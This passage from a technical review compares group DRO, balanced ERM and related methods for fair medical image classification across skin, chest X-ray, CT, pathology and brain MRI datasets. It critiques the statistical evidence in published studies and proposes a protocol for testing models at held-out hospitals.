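Resampling gave the worst group a higher AUROC on HAM10000 (by 0.008), and group DRO did on Fitzpatrick17k (by 0.011). Neither difference is large compared with the noise. A test set made of a tenth of HAM10000 has about 1,000 images, about 140 of them malignant. If 70 of those malignant lesions and 220 benign ones come from the older group, the standard error is about 0.03 for that group's AUROC and would be about 0.02 for the difference between two methods tested on the same images.

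In Zong and colleagues' results, resampling also beat group DRO on HAM10000 when patients were grouped by age, and group DRO also beat resampling on Fitzpatrick17k. But if the two methods were equally good, the results would still agree on both datasets a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a consistent pattern.

The comparison with ERM is less clean than the one between resampling and group DRO, because Tan and colleagues selected the ERM model by a different rule. For ERM, they chose the model closest to the ideal point. For the other methods, they looked first for models that outperformed this ERM model in both groups, and chose the one with the smallest gap between groups. If there were none, they looked for a model that improved the worse-served group at the other's expense. Failing that, they chose the model closest to ERM among those that were worse for both groups.

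This rule can reject the model with the best worst-group score because another has a smaller gap, so resampling and group DRO might have reached higher worst-group AUROCs than the table shows. Since both methods followed the same rule, it is less likely to favour one over the other.

Validation results also exaggerated the benefits of some methods. Last-layer retraining outperformed ERM for both groups on all seven of the benchmark's datasets in validation, but on only two in testing. Resampling did so on three datasets in validation and two in testing, and Group DRO on two in validation and one, Fitzpatrick17k, in testing. On five of the other datasets, Group DRO was worse than ERM for both groups on test data.

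The skin groups are also broad. Tan and colleagues describe the lighter group as types I to III, but the 48% share they report matches types I and II in Zong and colleagues' counts. Under either definition, the two darkest types are a minority of the darker group, so a method could improve that group's average without helping patients with the darkest skin.

### Baselines in papers that propose another method

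Papers that propose a new fairness method often include both resampling and group DRO as baselines. The researchers have an interest in their own method winning, so they may not tune the baselines very carefully. But they have no obvious reason to favor one baseline over the other, so these results are useful as a rough check.

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, tested such a method on CheXpert, with eight groups defined by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. They averaged results over four targets: "No Finding", an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and pneumothorax.

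Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, trained two much newer models, MedGemma-4B and QoQ-Med3-8B, on seven datasets. Both are vision-language models that write out their reasoning about an image before giving a diagnosis. The training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to the same question, rewards the correct ones and compares each answer with the others. The "group" in the name is this set of answers, not a group of patients. The researchers then repeated the training with either resampling or group DRO added.

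Their main measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. "Plain training" in the table is ERM for the CheXpert classifier and GRPO for the other two models. The gap is the difference between the best and worst groups.

| Model | Measure | Plain training | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert classifier | Overall AUROC | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
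| | AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | F1 | 0.301 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| | F1 gap | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.096 |
| MedGemma-4B | F1 | 0.312 | 0.284 | 0.327 |
| | F1 gap | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.087 |

No row gives the worst group's score, but the CheXpert figures allow a guess at how it changed. Compared with ERM, group DRO lowered overall AUROC by 0.017 and narrowed the gap by only 0.005. If the average loss across groups was about 0.017, and the best-served group lost about 0.005 more than the worst-served one, then the worst-served group lost at least 0.012. The same reasoning gives a loss of at least 0.005 for that group under resampling. These estimates are approximate because overall AUROC is not an average of the group AUROCs, and which group is worst can change. Still, group DRO's smaller gap probably reflects some levelling down rather than better performance for the worst-served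 patients.

For QoQ-Med3-8B, resampling and group DRO had almost identical F1 scores, and accuracies of 77.45% and 77.43%. For MedGemma-4B, group DRO had a clearly higher F1 and only a slightly larger gap between groups, so its worst group probably did better too. One of the paper's combined scores implies that group DRO's F1 was 0.314 rather than 0.327, but it would still be ahead. The results are averages of four runs, and the main comparison doesn't include standard deviations, so it's unclear how much of this lead is noise.

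The reinforcement learning reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so high loss doesn't mean quite the same thing as it does with cross-entropy. A result on MedGemma is useful evidence about current medical models, but it doesn't directly test the usual group DRO algorithm on a classifier.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison. Its balancing baseline was FairBatch, which changes how often it samples each group during training and so falls between group DRO and balanced ERM, which samples at fixed rates.

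The researchers trained each method with six random seeds on 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma and on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. To measure inequality, they divided the lowest true positive rate among the groups by the highest, did the same for false positive rates, and subtracted the average of the two ratios from 1. A score of 0 would mean equal error rates across groups.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain training | FairBatch | Group DRO |
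|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal maps | Inequality | 0.354 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| | Change in overall AUROC | – | −0.028 | −0.011 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Inequality | 0.254 | 0.195 | 0.163 |
| | Change in overall AUROC | – | −0.009 | −0.008 |

Group DRO had the lower inequality score on both datasets, but the differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05. It also lost less AUROC on the retinal maps, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance in training because each change has a standard error of only 0.002. On MIMIC-CXR, the two methods lost almost the same amount of AUROC.

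Neither method improved overall AUROC, and Kurian and colleagues do not report AUROC for the worst group. They included only chest X-rays with at least one of three conditions, so the results may not apply to a hospital where many X-rays are normal.

These papers don't consistently favour either method. Resampling did better on CheXpert, group DRO did better with MedGemma, and the two performed similarly with QoQ-Med3. This mixed result is roughly what we would expect from the larger benchmarks, although the measures differ too much to combine into a single estimate.

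### Whether balancing beats ordinary ERM

If group DRO and balanced ERM perform equally well, it may be because neither helps the worst-served patients. Much of the evidence from medical images fits this explanation when the groups are based on patient attributes.

The most favourable evidence for balancing comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that balanced ERM beat ordinary ERM in some cases, especially on AUROC. But in Zong and colleagues' benchmark, resampling had a better worst-group AUROC than ERM in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Tan and colleagues found gains of 0.001 on HAM10000 and 0.006 on Fitzpatrick17k, both well within the noise. In the newer papers, resampling lowered overall AUROC on CheXpert and F1 for both vision-language models, although it slightly raised the accuracy of those two models.

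An earlier study of hospital records came to a similar conclusion. Pfohl and colleagues tested five prediction tasks in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. For predicting deaths in hospital, balanced sampling generally didn't improve performance for any group, except that calibration error for Black patients fell by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0089). Group DRO improved calibration by a similarly small amount for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were defined by age, group DRO worsened AUROC and calibration mainly for younger patients.

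Ordinary ERM was also the best choice for nearly every group in the other four tasks. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that helping the worst-served patients may require more data or less noisy data, rather than another training objective. But their estimates for small groups were imprecise. For patients aged 18 to 30, the 95% interval for the ERM model's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.80, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement for that group.

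A simpler reason why many comparisons on medical images show no benefit from balancing is that the groups were already fairly balanced. Twelve of Zong and colleagues' 18 comparisons involved two groups, the smaller of which had more than a third of the images. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, resampling by sex raises women's share from 47.8% to 50%, which could hardly have a large effect on any model.

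The brain scans show how misleading small tests can be. Women supplied 47.5% of the scans, so resampling by sex again changed the training mix very little. Yet worst-group AUROC rose from 0.785 with ERM to 0.885 with resampling. Such a small change is very unlikely to have caused an improvement of 0.10, but a paper that tested only this dataset could have reported it as a large benefit of balancing.

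A fairer test would use groups of very different sizes, or an attribute strongly linked to the diagnosis. Age is such an attribute in HAM10000, where the share of malignant lesions rises from under 1% in the youngest patients to 32% in the oldest. Resampling by age doesn't change those percentages, so the model can still use signs of age to predict cancer.

Tan and colleagues also tested bias mimicking, a sampling method that gives every diagnosis the same mix of groups. On HAM10000, age therefore no longer predicts malignancy in the training data. Worst-group AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.847 for ERM and 0.848 for resampling by age. On Fitzpatrick17k it was 0.899, compared with 0.884 for ERM.

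An increase of 0.018 on HAM10000 is only about one standard error by the rough calculation above, but it is in the direction the earlier analysis of groupings predicts. It suggests that balancing may have done poorly partly because the wrong groups were balanced. A developer would do well to try balancing by attribute and diagnosis together before concluding that ERM is sufficient.

### Whether anything beats ordinary ERM

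Neither large benchmark found a fairness method that reliably beat a well-tuned ERM model. But a test with eleven methods and 18 comparisons can easily miss a useful improvement, and one method in Zong and colleagues' benchmark probably did provide one.

That method was SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), which needs no group labels. It averages the network's parameters over many consecutive training steps, rather than keeping those from a single step, and uses validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging. This is meant to find parameters that still work well when the data changes slightly.

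SWAD had an average rank of 2.79 on worst-group AUROC, compared with 5.12 for ERM. The researchers did not call this difference of 2.33 significant because the threshold for significance when comparing all eleven methods is about 3.6. But SWAD beat ERM in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and a sign test on those two methods alone gives a p-value of about 0.03.

This p-value is too low because SWAD was singled out as the best of ten alternatives and the 18 comparisons aren't independent. Correcting for testing all ten would remove the significance. But SWAD was ahead in all six chest X-ray comparisons, which have the largest test sets. Five of those gains were between 0.006 and 0.011, and the sixth, for age in CheXpert, was 0.062. SWAD also ranked first when Zong and colleagues tested models on data from another source, with an average rank of 1.75 compared with 3.88 for ERM.

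SWAD tended to improve performance for all groups, though sometimes more for the better-served ones, and on average its gap between groups ranked slightly worse than ERM's. For diagnosis, SWAD is still the better choice because the worst-served patients also benefit, even though it does less well by the standard of equality.

Tan and colleagues also found RandAugment promising. It randomly applies changes such as rotation, shifting and brightness adjustment to the training images. It did better than ERM for both groups on all seven of their datasets, at least marginally. On Fitzpatrick17k it raised worst-group AUROC from 0.884 to 0.902. On HAM10000 the worst group's AUROC stayed at 0.847, while the other group's rose.

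The ordinary training in all these studies already included some augmentation or pretrained networks, so the size of the benefit will depend on what a developer already does. Some augmentations may also be unsafe for particular tasks. Strong brightness changes, for example, could hide a faint pneumothorax, so a radiologist should check a sample of the altered images before training.

A developer can use weight averaging and augmentation with either balanced ERM or group DRO. None of these studies tested such combinations on medical images. A reasonable comparison would add the same averaging and augmentation to ordinary ERM, balanced ERM and group DRO, then check whether the choice of objective still makes a difference.

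## Testing the models at other hospitals

Most comparisons so far have tested models on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A developer who wants to use a model at another hospital faces two kinds of change, and group DRO protects against only one.

### Two kinds of shift

In a subpopulation shift, the model is used on the same groups it was trained on, but in different proportions. For example, a hospital might train a model on all its X-rays and then use it mainly on a geriatric ward. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call the other kind of change domain generalisation, where the images come from a hospital, scanner or population that the training data didn't include. The boundary isn't sharp, because a hospital that supplied only a few training images is almost as unfamiliar as one that supplied none.

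Suppose the new patients are a mixture of the training groups, with proportions $\beta_g$ that sum to 1. Then for any model,

$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g(\theta) \le \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

because an average can't exceed its largest term. Group DRO minimises the right-hand side, so it guards against every mixture of its training groups at once. The loss at a new hospital appears nowhere in the inequality, so the objective does nothing to limit it. The inequality also assumes that images within each group stay the same. A training hospital that replaces its scanner may become, in effect, a new hospital.

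In an invented example, hospitals A, B and C supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the training images. The table shows each model's loss.

| Training | A | B | C | Highest loss on any mixture | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| Balanced ERM | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Group DRO | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.360 |

If the patients and images at a fourth hospital, D, resemble some mixture of those at the other three, group DRO's loss there will be at most 0.38. But if D resembles an equal mixture of A and C, group DRO does worst of the three models. If D has a scanner that none of the other hospitals use, the loss could be 0.3 or 0.9 with any of the models.

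In a benchmark of 12 datasets, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that training the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points where there was a spurious correlation. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where the test set contained groups missing from training. The datasets with missing groups contained only ordinary photographs, but the reasoning applies equally to scanners missing from training.

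### When the age mix changes

Even for a subpopulation shift, group DRO needs enough images from each group to estimate its loss. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, tested what happens as one end of the age range becomes scarce. They sampled two chest X-ray datasets so that the training patients were younger than the test patients. (Their printed sampling formula gives the reverse, but their text describes the training set as younger.)

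The table shows how much the odds of a positive prediction changed with each decade of age among patients with the same diagnosis. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and finding | Age shift | ERM | Resampling by age | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, enlarged heart | None | 32.2% | 30.9% | 21.3% |
| | Strong | 32.3% | 38.0% | 35.9% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | None | 17.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
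| | Strong | 18.2% | 15.6% | 16.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, group DRO had a large advantage without a shift, but under a strong shift both group DRO and resampling did worse than ERM, probably because both methods gave a lot of weight to the few older patients left in training. The validation set had the same age mix as the training set, so it would not have revealed the problem. Kurian and colleagues don't report performance for the worst age band, so their results show that an improvement in fairness can disappear, but they don't show which method serves older patients best.

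### Whether fairness carries over

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest test of whether a model that is fair at its training hospital stays fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with six methods, including ERM, resampling and group DRO. The networks covered four labels ("No Finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart) and four ways to group patients (age, race, sex, and sex with race). The external tests used five X-ray collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

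The fairness gap here is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the model missed. On MIMIC-CXR, ERM's gap between age bands was as large as 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, its gap between the youngest and oldest bands was about 20 points. Resampling narrowed the gaps in some settings, and some group DRO models closed the gap for an enlarged heart while keeping a similar AUROC.

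A model's overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR predicted its AUROC on external data well, but its fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict its gap on external data. For effusion with patients grouped by age, the two gaps correlated at 0.98 across models. For pneumothorax with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

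One example shows how a gap can appear. An ERM model trained on CheXpert to recognise "No Finding" had almost no gap between women and men there. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of sick patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The new gap is the old one plus the difference between these changes:

$$0.1 + 3.9 - 0.8 = 3.2 \text{ points}$$

The model became worse for both sexes, and nothing in the CheXpert results would have warned a developer that women would lose more.

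Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for selecting a model based on its MIMIC-CXR results. They first excluded models with an AUROC well below that of the best ERM model. Then, in 42 external settings, they measured how much larger the selected model's gap was than the smallest gap any model achieved there. Two rules did better than selecting the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Both select the model whose internal features contain the least information about a patient's group. Among the six training methods, DANN, which trains the network to make group membership hard for a second model to predict, had the smallest average external gap, ahead of both resampling and group DRO.

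The published p-values for these comparisons, as small as $10^{-117}$, overstate the evidence. Comparing 42 settings with 42 others can't produce a value that small, so the calculation probably treated bootstrap repetitions as new data. The gap between groups can also shrink because a model gets worse for the better-served patients. These results are a good reason to distrust fairness measured at one hospital, but they don't show that DANN gives the worst-served patients a better diagnosis.

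### Hospitals as the groups

A developer with data from several hospitals can also treat each hospital as a group. Koh and colleagues did this with Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of a small square of tissue contains breast cancer. They trained on 302,436 squares from three hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on a fifth, which they chose because its slides looked the most different. The table shows average accuracy over ten random seeds.

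| Method | Training hospitals, new squares | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

ERM and group DRO both lost more than 20 points at the fifth hospital, and the difference between them there was only about 0.6 standard errors. Accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 6.4 points for ERM and 7.3 for group DRO, so comparing one run of each would give almost pure noise.

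Group DRO could do little here. Koh and colleagues had included equal numbers of tumour and normal squares from each hospital, so the hospital didn't predict the diagnosis. The main difference between hospitals was the colour of the stain, and reweighting the three training hospitals can't add a colour that none of them has. Moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Koh and colleagues didn't test balanced ERM.

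Newer work on these slides has made much more progress by changing the images or the network. In *MorphGen* (2025), models trained on one hospital at a time averaged 62.4% accuracy with plain ERM, 85.5% with ERM and augmented images, and 95.4% with a new method that uses the shapes of cells. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 algorithms on another pathology dataset, and ERM with random stain colours narrowly beat two methods that were more specialised.

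In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) made Camelyon17 harder by linking an artificial patient attribute to the hospitals. Last-layer retraining, a form of balanced ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 69.9%, compared with 55.2% for ERM. They didn't include group DRO. On chest X-rays from a dataset left out of training, last-layer retraining had an AUROC of 0.831 and ERM 0.801. SWAD, the weight-averaging method that transferred best in Zong and colleagues' benchmark, had 0.826.

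The most direct test of group DRO on chest X-rays with hospitals as groups is in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). The researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested them on PadChest, a dataset from Spain. They selected models using data from either the two training hospitals or a separate one, the NIH. The table gives average AUROC on PadChest over five repetitions.

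| Task | Hospital used for selection | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labels | Training hospitals | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| | NIH | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Pneumonia | Training hospitals | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| | NIH | 0.697 | 0.730 |

The methods differ by at most about two standard errors, and for the eight labels their ranking depends on which hospital the researchers used for selection. Training on PadChest itself gave 0.894 for the eight labels and 0.841 for pneumonia. Local data therefore mattered much more than the choice of objective, as with the extra Camelyon17 slide.

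Multi-hospital studies from 2025 and 2026 have done little to settle the choice between group DRO and balanced ERM. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance from the records of four hospital systems, includes both pooled training and group DRO by site, but it didn't repeat group DRO in the runs that left out a whole site. In a CT study, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, group DRO kept failing at one of four centres, probably because that centre's scans were unlike those from the other three.

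### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Adding a second hospital gives a model more varied images, but it can create a spurious correlation between hospital and diagnosis. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 2,000 of A's and 200 of B's show pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are 2,000/8,000 = 0.25 at A and 200/9,800 = 0.020 at B, so they are about 12 times as high at A. A network that recognises the hospital can use it as a clue to the diagnosis.

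| Training data | Pneumonia at A | Pneumonia at B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 20% | 2% | 12.25 |
| Equal weight for each hospital | 20% | 2% | 12.25 |
| Equal weight for each diagnosis | 67% | 14% | 12.25 |
| 9,000 of B's negatives discarded | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Equal weight for each hospital with each diagnosis | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Group DRO with hospitals as groups also leaves the ratio at 12.25. To break the link between hospital and diagnosis, either method needs groups that combine the two, as with chest drains.

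Careless balancing can also create a link between hospital and diagnosis. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia at both hospitals. A developer who is short of positive cases adds all 500 of B's positives to A's data, but only 500 of B's negatives. Pneumonia now appears in 50% of the images from B and 5% of those from A, which raises the odds ratio from 1 to 19.

Real hospitals differ as much as these invented ones. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found pneumothorax in 9.25% of CheXpert images and 0.31% of PadChest images. They also showed that a network could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 × 8 pixels.

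They then trained models on data from one hospital or two and tested them on patients from both, measuring accuracy for four groups defined by hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test set included patients from that hospital. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the rest, as expected if the model was relying on the hospital.

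Discarding negatives until both hospitals had the same prevalence improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of these. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful data. Compton and colleagues didn't try resampling or group DRO, which keep every image. The threshold may also have caused some of the harm. Median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia, so the models were probably classifying very few X-rays as positive, and a lower threshold might have helped.

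*Change is Hard* tests both methods on a chest X-ray dataset in which the hospital is a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 50.1% for ERM, 55.0% for resampling, 59.2% for group DRO and 61.4% for reweighting. These methods had no hospital labels, so they balanced only the diagnoses, which leaves the odds ratio between hospitals unchanged. Their gains probably come from raising the predicted probability of the rarer diagnosis. Resampling and reweighting, both versions of balanced ERM, differ from each other by more than either differs from group DRO, so these results are weak evidence for one objective over the other.

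### A test protocol

A developer with images from several hospitals could compare balanced ERM and group DRO as follows.

1. Tabulate the prevalence of each diagnosis by hospital and patient group before pooling anything. If prevalence differs a lot between hospitals, include training groups that combine hospital and diagnosis, and keep a model trained on a single hospital as a baseline.
2. Hold out whole hospitals. With five, train on three, select models on the fourth and test on the fifth, then rotate until each has been the test hospital. One external hospital isn't enough: *KHiM-Mamba* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.865 to 0.956 for one pathology method at the five Camelyon17 hospitals. In *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), group DRO's accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 72.0%, depending on which of four datasets the researchers left out.
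3. Score every method on the same patients. In *ARMD-Predict*, the researchers tested the Stanford-only model on all of another site's patients but the pooled model on only a subset, so those two results aren't directly comparable. They also used results from that site to choose between pooled models, which makes it less useful as an independent test.
4. Report every patient group at every hospital, with its number of positive cases and a confidence interval. For each group, give the change from the training hospitals as well as the gap, since a stable gap can hide a large loss for everyone.
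5. Train one more model with a small number of labelled images from the test hospital, and test it on that hospital's other patients. If this helps far more than changing the objective, collecting local data is the better use of effort.
6. Rank the methods again at each hospital, using several seeds. Treat each hospital as one observation, however many patients it has. If group DRO beats balanced ERM at all five hospitals, a two-sided sign test still gives a p-value of 0.0625. If the ranking changes from one hospital to the next, the developer has no good reason to expect either method to win at a sixth.

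## Cases where a worst-group method did better

When group DRO beat balanced ERM on medical images, the margin was usually small enough to be due to chance, as on Fitzpatrick17k. A few papers report much larger gains for group DRO or a variant of it. Before relying on one of these results, a developer should check whether the researchers also trained a balanced model, how many images the worst group had, and how much the results vary between training runs.

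### A CT study with five scans in its smallest group

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, from March 2026, covers two tasks. The first is to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans from four centres, with the centres as groups. The second is to distinguish adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, COVID-19 and healthy lungs, with eight groups defined by sex and diagnosis. The second task has 734 training scans, including 125 of women with adenocarcinoma but only five of women with squamous cell carcinoma.

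The researchers added a penalty to group DRO, intended to stop one hard group from taking all the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_g w_g\, \ell_g + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w \,\|\, u)$$

Here $w_g$ is a group's weight, $\ell_g$ is its loss, and $u$ gives every group the same weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term grows as the weights become less equal. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary group DRO. The paper describes a large $\alpha$ as a return to ERM, but it pushes the group weights toward equality, which is closer to balanced ERM.

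The overall scores below average F1 over the diagnoses and then over the centres (first task) or the sexes (second task).

| Training | First task | Second task | Women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.804 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| Focal loss | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.462 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.817 | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.333 |
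| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.726 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 1$ | – | 0.787 | 0.316 |

Focal loss, which doesn't use group labels, gives less weight to scans that the network already classifies confidently. With the setting used here, a scan's loss is multiplied by 0.25 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, and by 0.01 when that probability is 0.9. Neither baseline balances sex and diagnosis together, so the study can't show whether adaptive weights beat equal ones. Ordinary group DRO did worse than focal loss on the first task, although the paper describes it as an improvement on both baselines.

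A more basic problem is that the penalty, as written, has no effect on training. The network's update treats the group weights as constants, and the KL term depends only on those weights, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The weights follow the usual group DRO rule, which doesn't include $\alpha$. If the code matches the equations, the runs with five different values of $\alpha$ were all ordinary group DRO.

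On that reading, the five runs on the second task average 0.790, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The best of five such runs would typically score about 0.815, which matches the reported result. The average is 0.014 above the single focal loss run, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.023 if focal loss varies as much. For women with squamous cell carcinoma, the five runs average 0.437, below focal loss. On the first task, the four group DRO results average 0.80, below both baselines.

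To have the intended effect, the penalty would have to restrain the choice of weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{w} \left( \sum_g w_g\, \ell_g - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w \,\|\, u) \right)$$

For fixed losses, the weights that solve the inner problem are proportional to $e^{\ell_g/\alpha}$. If two groups had losses of 1.2 and 0.2, the group with the higher loss would get 7.4 times as much weight as the other with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.7 times as much with $\alpha = 1$. A developer could implement this by raising each old weight to the power $1 - \eta_q\alpha$ before the usual multiplication, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights. This pulls the weights back towards equality at every step.

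The small batches also put the rarest group at a disadvantage. Each batch holds eight scans, and the paper doesn't mention balanced sampling. With ordinary sampling, women with squamous cell carcinoma would appear in about 5% of batches, compared with 78% for women with adenocarcinoma. Even with equal group weights, the rarer group would influence training only about a fifteenth as much as the other. Its weight would also tend to fall because most batches would not include it. If both groups had a loss of 0.5, the rarer group's weight would fall by about 28% relative to the other's in each pass through the data. Resampling by group would avoid both problems.

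The gain for these women also depends on very few validation scans. F1 is twice the number of cases found, divided by the sum of that figure and the number of errors. A score of 0.636 is 14/22, which fits seven cases found and eight errors. Focal loss's 0.462 fits three cases found and seven errors, or six and fourteen. Yet this group accounts for more than half of the improvement in the overall score from 0.777 to 0.815. The researchers used the same validation scans for early stopping and did not repeat any runs.

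In the first task, every method scored low at centre 2 because of how the scores are calculated. Each centre's score averages the F1 for COVID-19 and the F1 for its absence. Centre 2 has 45 validation scans without COVID-19 and none with it, so no model can score above 0.5 there. The methods in the main comparison scored between 0.477 and 0.489, which means they classified 41 to 43 of the 45 scans correctly. The paper attributes the low scores to an unfamiliar scanner or protocol, but the training data included 204 scans from this centre, and group DRO did not fail there.

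One earlier challenge entry scored 0.512 at centre 2, which is impossible on these validation scans. The organisers probably evaluated the challenge entries on other data, so the study's lead over them doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison either.

### Brain scans and synthetic images

Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, used a stronger baseline. They oversampled rare diagnoses and demographic groups for every model, so what they call ERM is roughly balanced ERM. They trained each model on five different splits of brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers.

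In one experiment, a network predicted a person's sex, and people over 55 made up 0%, 1%, 10% or 25% of the training data. Group DRO, with age bands as groups, consistently improved performance for the worst group, but only marginally at 0% and 1%. The training set had 52 people over 55 at 1% and 572 at 10%.

At 0%, there were no older people in the training data, so any gain can't come from giving them more weight. It could come from regularisation, because Pombo and colleagues searched for the best L2 penalty for group DRO but describe no such search for ERM. This difference in tuning might also explain part of the gain at 10% and 25%. The researchers plot the worst-group results but don't give the numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

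The results were less favourable when age was related to the diagnosis. The network had to identify people with a high volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright areas on MRI that are more common with age. Group DRO helped when older people were the rare group and made up at least 10% of the data, but it didn't help at any share when younger people were rare, even with 2,101 of them in training. This is probably because few younger people have high volumes, which grouping by age and sex alone can't change.

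Group DRO on its own also did not improve on oversampled ERM in any version of the data where the researchers created a strong spurious correlation. They began with all the older men who had high volumes, then added an even mix of other people. In one version, this raised the correlation between sex and high volume from its natural 0.04 to 0.84.

CounterSynth, the researchers' own method, did better in all these experiments. It deforms a real scan so that the brain looks younger, older or like that of the other sex, while largely preserving signs of disease. The researchers added synthetic scans until the rare group was as large as the others. In the sex prediction task with 25% older people, this nearly closed the performance gap between the best and worst groups under both ERM and group DRO, leaving little for adaptive weights to improve.

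The printed numbers come from a different task, predicting age. With no men in the training data, synthetic scans reduced the average error for men from 5.14 to 3.89 years. When men made up 25% of the training data, their error fell from 3.80 to 2.92 years, while the error for women barely changed. The researchers left group DRO out of this task because its training was unstable.

Unlike the other methods, CounterSynth learned from another 15,000 UK Biobank scans, which presumably included plenty of people from the groups missing in the main training set. Adding those real scans to a balanced model's training data might have worked as well or better. The experiment therefore shows that more information about a scarce group helps, but not that synthetic scans are better than real ones.

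### Tiny groups and a strong spurious correlation

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports the largest gains for group DRO over a form of balancing. Delzer and Bender started with ERM networks that had learned a spurious correlation, then tried several ways to correct them. Two of their five datasets were medical.

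One experiment used slides from two Camelyon17 hospitals, which differ in colour. In the version with two rare groups, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer came from the other. In the version with one rare group, each hospital supplied half of the healthy tissue, but one supplied 2% of the cancer and the other 98%. Each version had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group.

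The other dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The number of cell layers shows how mature a follicle is, but a network can often predict maturity correctly from the follicle's size.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 8 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 8 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
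| Follicles | 93 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The Camelyon17 test set has 1,700 images per group, so the choice of test images can't explain leads of 31 and 15 points. Variation between training runs might explain some of the difference, but the tables have no error bars to show how much.

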